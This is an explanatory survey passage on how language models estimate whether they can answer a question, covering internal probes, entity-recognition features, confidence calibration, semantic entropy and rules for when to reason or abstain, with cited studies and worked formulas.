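Training on trivia transferred only partly to other tasks. In arithmetic, P(IK) ranked the questions well, but its values were far off, as measured by the Brier score. On the passages, it was low for nearly every question, including those the model could answer. Training on more tasks helped with the word problems, even though the training included none. However, it also turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

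For the word problems, the model wrote out its working before answering, so P(IK) predicted whether it would succeed with reasoning, not whether it could answer at once. A single probability of success also can't show what the model lacks, since it should be low both for a fact the model never learned and for a product it can't compute at once.

P(IK) responds to more than the question's topic. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. For word problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints copied from other problems lowered it. Kadavath and colleagues had not trained P(IK) on articles or hints.

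### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

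For each direction, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown ones. Some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. The directions that separated the two groups most clearly were in the middle layers. One "unknown" direction was active for "Michael Joordan", for the film title "20 Angry Men" and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

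To find out whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one of them to the activations at the name and at the tokens after the question:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the original activation vector, d is the direction and α sets the strength. The experiment used 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 decline nearly all of them. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction had a small effect overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

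These changes show that the directions affect whether the model answers. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the normal activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the directions matter at their usual strength. The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which is needed to retrieve facts about it.

The model's explicit statements reflected this information poorly. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, the 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know. Adding the "known" direction made it lean slightly further towards "yes".

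### The circuit that suppresses declining

In 2025 Anthropic described how such recognition could control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. Its researchers broke the model's computation down into features, which are similar to the directions above, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others. They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. Their account of the circuit is as follows:

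1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question. These favour a reply that begins with an apology, so declining is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, it also activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
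4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
5. Other features can then determine the answer, "Basketball".

When the model is asked about Michael Batkin, steps 3 and 4 do not occur, and it declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

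Contrary to the researchers' expectations, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model does not know the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less well-known researcher. The question about Curie's landlady could produce the same kind of error, since Curie's name would activate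 the "known" features whatever the question was.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a small Gemma chat model's activations differed just before right and wrong answers, leaving out the questions it declined. The test covered films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost all questions about players. One direction in the activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same direction was active where something was uncertain or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. This suggests that the model had some information about its coming errors that did not lead it to decline.

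### Scoring a question before the model writes anything

Ferrando and colleagues needed questions with known answers to find their directions. Internal Confidence, a score proposed by Chen and Varoquaux (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, requires no training. The prompt asks the model whether it is capable of answering a question accurately, yes or no. The method converts the activations at each layer l and at each token n after the question into a probability of "Yes" and takes a weighted average:

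Internal Confidence = Σ_n Σ_l w(n, l) × P(Yes | h(n, l))

The weights fall off as exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token. If d increases by 1 per layer, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest about 1%. The method therefore gives little weight to the middle layers, where Ferrando and colleagues found their clearest directions.

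Chen and Varoquaux tested three open models on trivia, science questions and GSM8K word problems. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right. The average AUROC of Internal Confidence was 0.569 for Phi-3-mini, 0.624 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-14B. Using only the probability of "Yes" at the last layer and token gave 0.578, 0.600 and 0.596, so averaging over layers and tokens helped the two larger models but not the smallest. On the word problems, a simpler measure, the entropy of the model's token predictions, did better than Internal Confidence for all three models. An AUROC of 0.656 means that a question the model can answer scores higher than one it can't about two times in three, which is too unreliable for deciding individual cases.

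Trained detectors do better, but many use the answer as well as the question. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained detectors on four types of internal data from Qwen3.5-9B: activations, token probabilities, attention patterns, and measures of how much each layer adds. The model had to answer at once, without explanation. When it answered from memory alone, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.839 on new questions from the training datasets, compared with 0.834 for activations alone.

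To find out where the signal was, Liu and colleagues removed the data for one part of the text at a time and retrained the detector. Removing the answer tokens lowered the detector's score the most, and they conclude that it relies mainly on the answer. But when the model answered from memory, the score fell by only about 0.01. The detector had only the data for the question left, so most of the signal must have been available there too. The separation was not perfect, because some of the data for the question tokens measured how strongly the answer tokens attended to them. Even so, the result suggests that a model's activations contain more information about its chances of answering correctly than Internal Confidence extracts, though the two studies used different models and questions.

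### When a probe does better than the answer

A probe can sometimes find the right answer in the activations of a model that answers wrongly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for simpler explanations of this than hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, always answered "yes", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

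The researchers then looked at the model's scores for the two possible replies. If it can say only "yes" or "no", its answer depends on the margin

m = z(yes) − z(no)

and it says "yes" whenever m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, margins of 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one both produce a "yes", although a threshold between them would give two right answers. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument that the researchers had not used to choose it. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins so that about half fell below zero.

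| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when limited to "yes" or "no" | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the smallest model, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5, so the margin accounts for about five-sixths of the gap between the answers and the probe. The remaining gap was 0.076, and it fell to about 0.01 in the larger models. In this test, most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the output scores, but the answers didn't reflect it because the model's threshold was badly placed.

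The probe's score also partly reflects how plausible the conclusion is on its own. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, because some of the altered conclusions were implausible. When the change only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had checked the conclusion against the premises to some extent.

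In another test, the smallest model had to say whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given point. It again said "yes" to everything. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For four to six moves, the figures fell to 0.538 and 0.581, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. We would expect this if the model had no procedure for the task and so had not worked out the answer. However, Villuri and colleagues probed for the right answer, not for a sign that the model lacked one.

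### Whether the signals detect extrapolation

Some internal signals respond to things absent from the training data. Ferrando and colleagues tested their directions on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often than for known songs, and the "known" directions less often. For names, at least, this counts against the argument that a fitted model has no internal sign that an input lies outside its training data.

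New combinations of familiar parts are harder to detect. A signal that responds to unfamiliar names would miss 23 × 47 × 61 × 38, because every number in it is familiar. P(IK) is more promising here, because it ranked arithmetic questions well after training only on trivia. But harder arithmetic questions tend to contain longer numbers, and P(IK) may partly be responding to length.

A signal of likely success also differs from a signal of extrapolation. If the training data repeat a popular misconception many times, a question about it requires no extrapolation, yet the model is likely to get it wrong. A model with a reliable method of multiplying will correctly calculate a product that no one has ever written down. A good signal of success should therefore be low for the misconception and high for the product, the opposite of a good signal of extrapolation. Except for the test with new songs,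 these studies sorted questions by whether the model answered correctly, not by whether the training data covered them, so their results are evidence about success.

### Other domains and languages

A probe may fail on questions unlike those used to train it. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on questions that combine several facts and tested it on three datasets of simpler questions. When the model answered from memory, the detector's AUROC was 0.924, 0.814 and 0.874 on these datasets, compared with 0.839 on the original ones. These scores are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ in how easy it is to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the third dataset, methods that sample ten more answers and measure their agreement did better, scoring up to 0.921. The simpler questions were still short and factual, so the change was much smaller than the one from trivia to story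 passages, where P(IK) failed.

Changing the language also weakens the signal. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on internal data from six models as they answered questions in English or Arabic. When detectors were tested in the language they were trained on, the highest AUROC for any model was 0.829 in English and 0.798 in Arabic. Detection was worse for every model when the detector was trained on the English version of the questions and tested on the Arabic version, or the reverse. The loss was smaller for two multilingual models, Phi-4-mini and Aya, than for models built mainly for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the data for each language separately, so using such a detector in a new language requires a sample of answers in that language. The detectors use data from the whole answer, so the study does not show whether a signal taken before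 the answer would transfer as well.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe could predict a model's errors well by recognising hard questions, without detecting any self-knowledge in the model. Some questions are hard for every model because they concern obscure facts or need many steps.

Several results show how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model will succeed. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on only the text of the question and answer, without the model's internal state. On the original datasets, these scored within a few points of the full detector, but they did considerably worse on some of the new ones. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Before the model answered, four simple features of the problem, including its length and the number of premises, predicted success on new forms of argument better than any probe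 did.

Activations can also reveal errors that another model made. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had small models read a source document and a text that GPT-4 or another model had written from it. They trained classifiers mostly on the small models' activations, plus features such as word overlap, to detect statements that the source did not support. The small models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the best AUROC ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. On an unfamiliar collection of texts, it ranged from 0.733 to 0.768. The small models had not written the texts, so self-knowledge can't explain this result. But a text and its source give any competent reader the evidence needed to compare them, whereas nothing in the birthday question shows whether a particular model learned the date.

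The most direct test compares two models that know different things. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. They picked out the trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

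Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same questions. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's successes, at 0.846 compared with 0.872. Most of what the models learned from P(IK) training on trivia therefore applied to both. Such a score can still help decide which questions need more reasoning or a search, because errors are most common on difficult questions. It is less useful for identifying which of two equally obscure birthdays the model has learned.

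## Deciding whether to answer at once or to reason

A warning that an immediate answer is likely to be wrong is most useful when the answer requires a procedure, because the model can then work through the steps before answering. For example, it can calculate 23 × 47 × 61 × 38 in a few lines of working. If the warning is about an obscure birthday, the model should search for the date or say "I don't know".

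### When extra reasoning pays

Let p₀ be the probability that a model's immediate answer is right, and p₁ the probability that its answer is right after reasoning. If a right answer is worth V and reasoning takes n extra tokens that cost c each, in money and delay, then reasoning pays when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c × n

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents, a wrong one is worth nothing, and 500 tokens of reasoning cost half a cent. Reasoning must then raise the probability of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. With some plausible probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

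| Question | Right at once | Right after reasoning | Value of the gain | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 | 0.5 cents |
| 23 × 47 × 61 × 38 | 2% | 97% | 9.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Obscure birthday | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 | 0.5 cents |

A well-calibrated model has low confidence in its immediate answers to both the product and the birthday, but only the product is worth reasoning about. A rule such as "reason when confidence is below 50%" would waste tokens on the birthday. If a wrong answer also does harm worth L, then V + L replaces V in the formula. Smaller gains in accuracy then justify reasoning, but the gain for the birthday is still zero.

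A cut-off on confidence assumes that reasoning helps equally with all doubtful answers. The comparison of immediate and reasoned answers on MMLU by Yang and colleagues makes this easier to see. They calculated r_c, the share of wrong immediate answers that reasoning corrected, and r_o, the share of right ones that it spoiled. If these rates were the same for every question, the expected gain would be

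p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀) × r_c − p₀ × r_o

With reasoning, Qwen 7B corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers (r_c) and changed 11.4% of its right answers to wrong ones (r_o). If we ignore the extra tokens, reasoning would be worthwhile whenever p₀ was below 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.114), or 76%. For Qwen 1.5B, r_c was 29.9% and r_o was 32.8%, so the cut-off would be only 48%. But for the birthday question, the formula with Qwen 7B's rates predicts a gain of 36 points, when the true gain is about zero. A good rule therefore needs an estimate of how likely reasoning is to correct the particular answer.

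### The feeling of rightness

People also have to decide whether to reconsider a first answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the price that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20 (Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, 2013).

In many theories of reasoning, fast automatic processes produce a first answer, and slower deliberate thinking may or may not follow. The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that the fast processes produce both an answer and a "feeling of rightness" that comes with it (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017). In a separate 2017 review, Ackerman and Thompson define this feeling as how right the first solution to come to mind feels.

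*Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on research methods, cites several studies in which Thompson and colleagues found that people with a stronger feeling of rightness about their first answer spent less time reasoning before their final one. Thompson and Morsanyi (2012) attribute this feeling to fluency, the ease with which the first answer comes. Fluency is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is, so people can feel sure of a bad answer and not reconsider it. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) tested whether the feeling depends instead on how quickly people can give their response. In two experiments, varying this time affected neither the feeling nor the amount of reflection.

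An ordinary transformer has a fixed depth, so it has no direct equivalent of a slow first answer. The nearest counterpart to the feeling of rightness is a confidence signal, such as a token probability or the output of a probe, and it can mislead in a similar way. If a model has learned a popular misconception, high confidence will stop it from reasoning when reasoning might have exposed the error. Low confidence can also make a model reason too much about a question that reasoning is unlikely to help with, such as a person's birthday.

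### Routers and models that choose for themselves

A separate router is a small model that reads the question and sends it to a fast or a slow mode. To train one, developers can run the main model many times on each question, with and without reasoning, and record the difference in its success rate. With the probabilities in the table, the difference is 95 percentage points for the product and zero for the capital and the birthday. A router that learned only whether immediate answers were right would treat the product and the birthday alike, although reasoning helps only with the product.

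*DynamicMind* (2025) gives a single model fast, normal and slow modes by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The fast prompt instructs the model to answer with its first thought, without reasoning, while the slow prompt instructs it to break the problem into small steps.

*DUMA* (2023), an early design for a chatbot, used a fast model and a slow one but no separate router. The fast model produced a true-or-false flag with each reply. If the flag was true, the slow model worked on the problem and passed its result back to the fast model, which wrote the reply. The design depends on the fast model flagging the problems it cannot solve alone.

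A hybrid model can answer with or without reasoning and chooses for itself. One way to train the choice is to subtract a small charge for every token from the reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

The constant λ sets how much each token reduces the reward. When the model tries both short and long responses, short ones receive a higher reward for the capital and long ones for the product. For the birthday, both are nearly always wrong, but short ones receive a smaller penalty. The model can learn this without computing an explicit estimate of its confidence, but to choose well on a new question, it must recognise what kind of question it is. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly says that such mechanisms rely on how well a model can detect the complexity of the input in advance.

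*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI companies' documentation as of May 2026, reports that Anthropic's adaptive thinking feature lets the model decide for each request whether to think and how much. Developers can adjust the depth with an effort setting, but they cannot predict exactly when the model will reason. OpenAI's reasoning models return a summary of the reasoning and the number of tokens it took, but not the full text. A developer can therefore measure how much reasoning a question triggered. To find out whether the reasoning was necessary, the developer also has to run the same question with as little reasoning as the model allows.

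### A fast answer followed by verification

Another option is to try a quick answer and then check it. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, trained models to do this in four stages, each with its own reward:

1. Fast thinking: the model answers within 1,000 tokens and earns a reward if it is right.
2. Verification: it checks the answer, using up to 6,000 tokens, and ends with "yes" or "no".
3. Slow thinking: if the fast answer was wrong, the model has up to 6,000 tokens to find another one.
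4. Summarization: it condenses a successful slow solution into at most 1,000 tokens. The reward is higher if the summary reaches the same answer and resembles what the model would write in the fast stage.

When the model is in use, no one knows whether its fast answer is right, so its own "yes" or "no" about that answer decides whether slow thinking follows. Summarization is used only in training, to make slow solutions available to the fast stage. The fast stage allows 1,000 tokens, which leaves room for intermediate steps, so success there does not show that the model has a fast path in the strict sense.

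The reward for verification discourages the model from giving the same verdict every time. A correct "yes" receives a reward of 1 − a and a correct "no" receives a, where a is the recent accuracy of the fast answers. When a is 0.25, a model that always writes "no" receives 0.25 on three quarters of the questions, and one that always writes "yes" receives 0.75 on one quarter. Both average about 0.19, so the model can only do better by telling right answers from wrong ones.

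Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.3% across a set of mathematics and science tests with this method, compared with 25.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a version of the model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the figures were 51.0% and 45.9%. The fast stage alone brought the first model to 25.2%, almost as high as its score after ordinary training with a much larger token limit.

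In an earlier version of the paper, Chung and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes. Without summarization, the first model's final accuracy stayed the same, but its accuracy in the fast stage fell by about 2 points, which is some evidence that practice at condensing long solutions improves short ones. When they gave the second model fast answers from its untrained version, its final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%, so verification and slow thinking could not make up for a very poor start.

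When the model used every stage, Thinker's responses were generally longer than those from ordinary training, mostly because the model verified the same answer repeatedly. The method also uses tokens to check easy answers, and it needs a check that is more reliable than the first attempt. A model can check a product by multiplying in a different order, but it has no comparable way to check a birthday. The experiments covered only two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, so the gains may differ for larger ones.

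### Predicting success before an attempt

Predicting from the question alone whether reasoning will succeed would take less compute. Some findings from 2025 make this seem feasible. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* cites Sheng and colleagues, who found that models largely plan their reasoning before they start to write, and Dong and colleagues, who could predict features of a response from early activations.

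Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested such predictions on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. When they asked a model whether it could answer a question correctly, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were of little use. Accuracy on the questions with the highest scores was often close to accuracy on all questions, or even lower. Probes on the model's activations did better. Qwen solved 43% of a set of Olympiad problems, but 69% of the tenth that the best question-only method ranked highest. For Phi-3, the figures were 16% and 34%. The activations therefore contain useful information before the model starts, but much of the outcome remains uncertain, partly because random sampling can lead the same model to reason differently from one attempt to the next.

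It may also be more useful to ask models about effort and ability than about confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Some of this improvement may come from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. The researchers also report that ratings of effort and ability made before an attempt were more reliable for choosing which tasks to answer.

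Effort ratings best predicted failure on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on tasks that need recall. This suggests a way to tell a missing procedure from a missing fact. If a model reported high effort for a multiplication, a system could have it reason, and if it reported low ability for a person's birthday, the system could search. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how well the ratings predicted failure, not whether more reasoning would have prevented it.

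The decision rule needs two predictions for the same question, one of success when answering at once and one of success after reasoning. A single score such as P(IK) or Internal Confidence provides at most one of these. A low probability of success after reasoning doesn't justify answering at once, since the immediate answer may be even less likely to be right.

### Giving up partway

A model doesn't have to settle the matter in advance, because the reasoning itself reveals whether it is going well. Davidov and colleagues define the value of an unfinished response as the probability that its final answer will be right:

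V = P(final answer right | question and text so far)

The model stops when V falls below r, the value of a fallback such as asking a person or a stronger model, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. In a conference presentation, Davidov and colleagues gave the example of a model that has to halve 24 and has written "To halve 24 : 24". It will write "÷" next with probability 0.82, which raises V to 0.95, or "×" with probability 0.18, which lowers V to 0.27. Before this step, V is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

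0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83

If the fallback is worth 0.5, the model continues after "÷" and stops after "×".

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is exact, this rule is never worse on average than finishing every response or deciding from the question alone. It can do worse than a single check at a later point, because it may stop a model that would have recovered from a bad start. In practice, they estimate V at each token with a small network trained on the model's activations.

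With the cut-off set so that the models answered only a tenth of the Olympiad problems, Qwen got 91% of its answers right and Phi-3 got 64%, far above the 69% and 34% from the question alone. But out of 100 problems, Qwen would answer ten and get about nine right, whereas if it finished all of them it would get 43 right and 57 wrong. Such a high cut-off makes sense only if the fallback is good or wrong answers do serious harm. A fixed r also doesn't adjust for how much work is left. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly solved problem can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

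The estimator carried over well between school problems and Olympiad problems, though both are mathematics. An estimator that used only the text of the reasoning might work less well. A different paper also called *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common failure on problems beyond a model's ability was reasoning that looked valid but contained subtle errors.

A model can also learn to abstain without a separate estimator. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, used reinforcement learning that ranked a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The prompt specified how cautious the model should be. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share of right answers fell by only 3.1 points, so most of the wrong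 answers became abstentions. Before abstaining, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it lacked the necessary techniques.

Reaching an answer is another reason to stop reasoning. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, note that reasoning models often continue long after they have reached their answer, and that cutting the reasoning at the right point barely affects accuracy. Under the decision rule, confidence is high at that point and further tokens bring no gain. Questions with a missing condition need separate treatment because reasoning cannot reach an answer to them.

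### Why a learned rule can go stale

Both probabilities in the decision rule depend on the model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, immediate accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.9% for Qwen 1.5B to 79.5% for Qwen 32B. Reasoning added 4.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.5 for the 32-billion one. A larger model answers more questions correctly at once, so reasoning has fewer errors to correct.

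Newer models also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this ability to the perplexity of the base model, which measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ_i log p(token_i) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a written chain, and that some changes in architecture do too. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger draganover collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and reasoning without a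 written chain in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026).

Looping is one change in architecture that could have this effect. A looped transformer sends its tokens through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026), so it can carry out more serial steps per token than an ordinary transformer with the same layers. GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way. With enough passes, a model might compute a product internally that an earlier model had to work out in writing.

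In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's base models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply by GPT-6.2. Some of this may be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text for the test. If the trend is real, a router built for GPT-4 might have gone out of date slowly, but one built for GPT-5.2 could be badly out of date for GPT-6.2.

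Suppose a new model gets the product right 96% of the time at once and 98% of the time after reasoning. At the earlier prices, the gain is worth 0.2 cents and the reasoning costs 0.5 cents, so the model should answer at once. A router trained on the old model would still send the question to the slow mode. If a company switched to a smaller model instead, the router could make the opposite mistake and skip reasoning that the smaller model needs. A separate router therefore needs new training data whenever the main model changes, while a hybrid model can relearn the choice during its own training. If tokens became ten times cheaper, reasoning about the product would cost the new model 0.05 cents, less than the 0.2-cent gain, so it should reason after all.

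## Confidence before and after reasoning

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. Users of those models have to estimate confidence from the output by looking at token probabilities, asking the model how sure it is, or asking the same question several times. Written reasoning affects all three measures.

### Measuring confidence from outside the model

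Token probabilities take no extra computation when the provider reveals them, but they are hard to interpret after reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 with the same weights and its thinking mode on and off. A high probability for the answer's tokens was a sign that the 8-billion-parameter model was right when thinking was off, but wrong when thinking was on. A model that has already reached an answer in its reasoning may repeat it with near certainty whether or not it is correct. That would explain why the probability becomes uninformative, but not why a high probability becomes a sign of error.

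Stated confidence works with any model and takes only a few tokens, but a model's statements need not be consistent with each other. Podolak and Verma (2025) note in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

Sampling several answers reveals such conflicts directly. A simple count would treat "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" as different answers, so researchers often use semantic entropy, which counts meanings instead of wordings:

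1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model.
3. Calculate p_k, the share of the answers in each group k.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

Podolak and Verma illustrate this with the question of where Charles Babbage was born. If five answers mean Cambridge and two mean London, then

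H = −(5/7) log₂(5/7) − (2/7) log₂(2/7) = 0.86 bits

The entropy would be zero if all seven answers matched and 2.81 bits if all seven differed. Babbage was born in London, so the most common answer is wrong, but the disagreement among the answers is some indication of this. The drawback is having to generate several answers to every question and group them.

### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy should work well for the obscure birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, so its entropy was as high as it could be. But if a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy is then zero.

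Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers to each question and identified the errors on which all 15 agreed. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 for errors on which the answers varied. The score is low partly because the researchers selected these errors for their agreement. Its practical importance depends on how common such errors are. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of this agreement came from a bias toward certain answer positions. The 48% is also approximate, because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model version.

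Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of times the model gave the wrong answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are "12", C is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. On the MATH-500 mathematics test, turning thinking on raised the average C from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter version. C rose for both models on all five tests.

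The model got fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, so part of the rise in C could have come from a change in which problems counted. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and C still rose in all nine cases with enough data. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which most of the model's answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%. A user who samples several reasoned answers will therefore see fewer errors, but disagreement between the answers will reveal a smaller share of them.

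### Better calibration in reasoning models

Yoon and colleagues tested how reasoning affects stated confidence by comparing six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four are multiple-choice tests that need more reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence in it, and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

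The reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. For the multiple-choice tests, this count includes the Brier score and AUROC but not ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Including ECE would lower the count to 32. The table shows the results on factual questions for one reasoning model from each family.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
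|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 71% → 77% | 0.207 → 0.063 | 51% → 54% | 0.403 → 0.226 |

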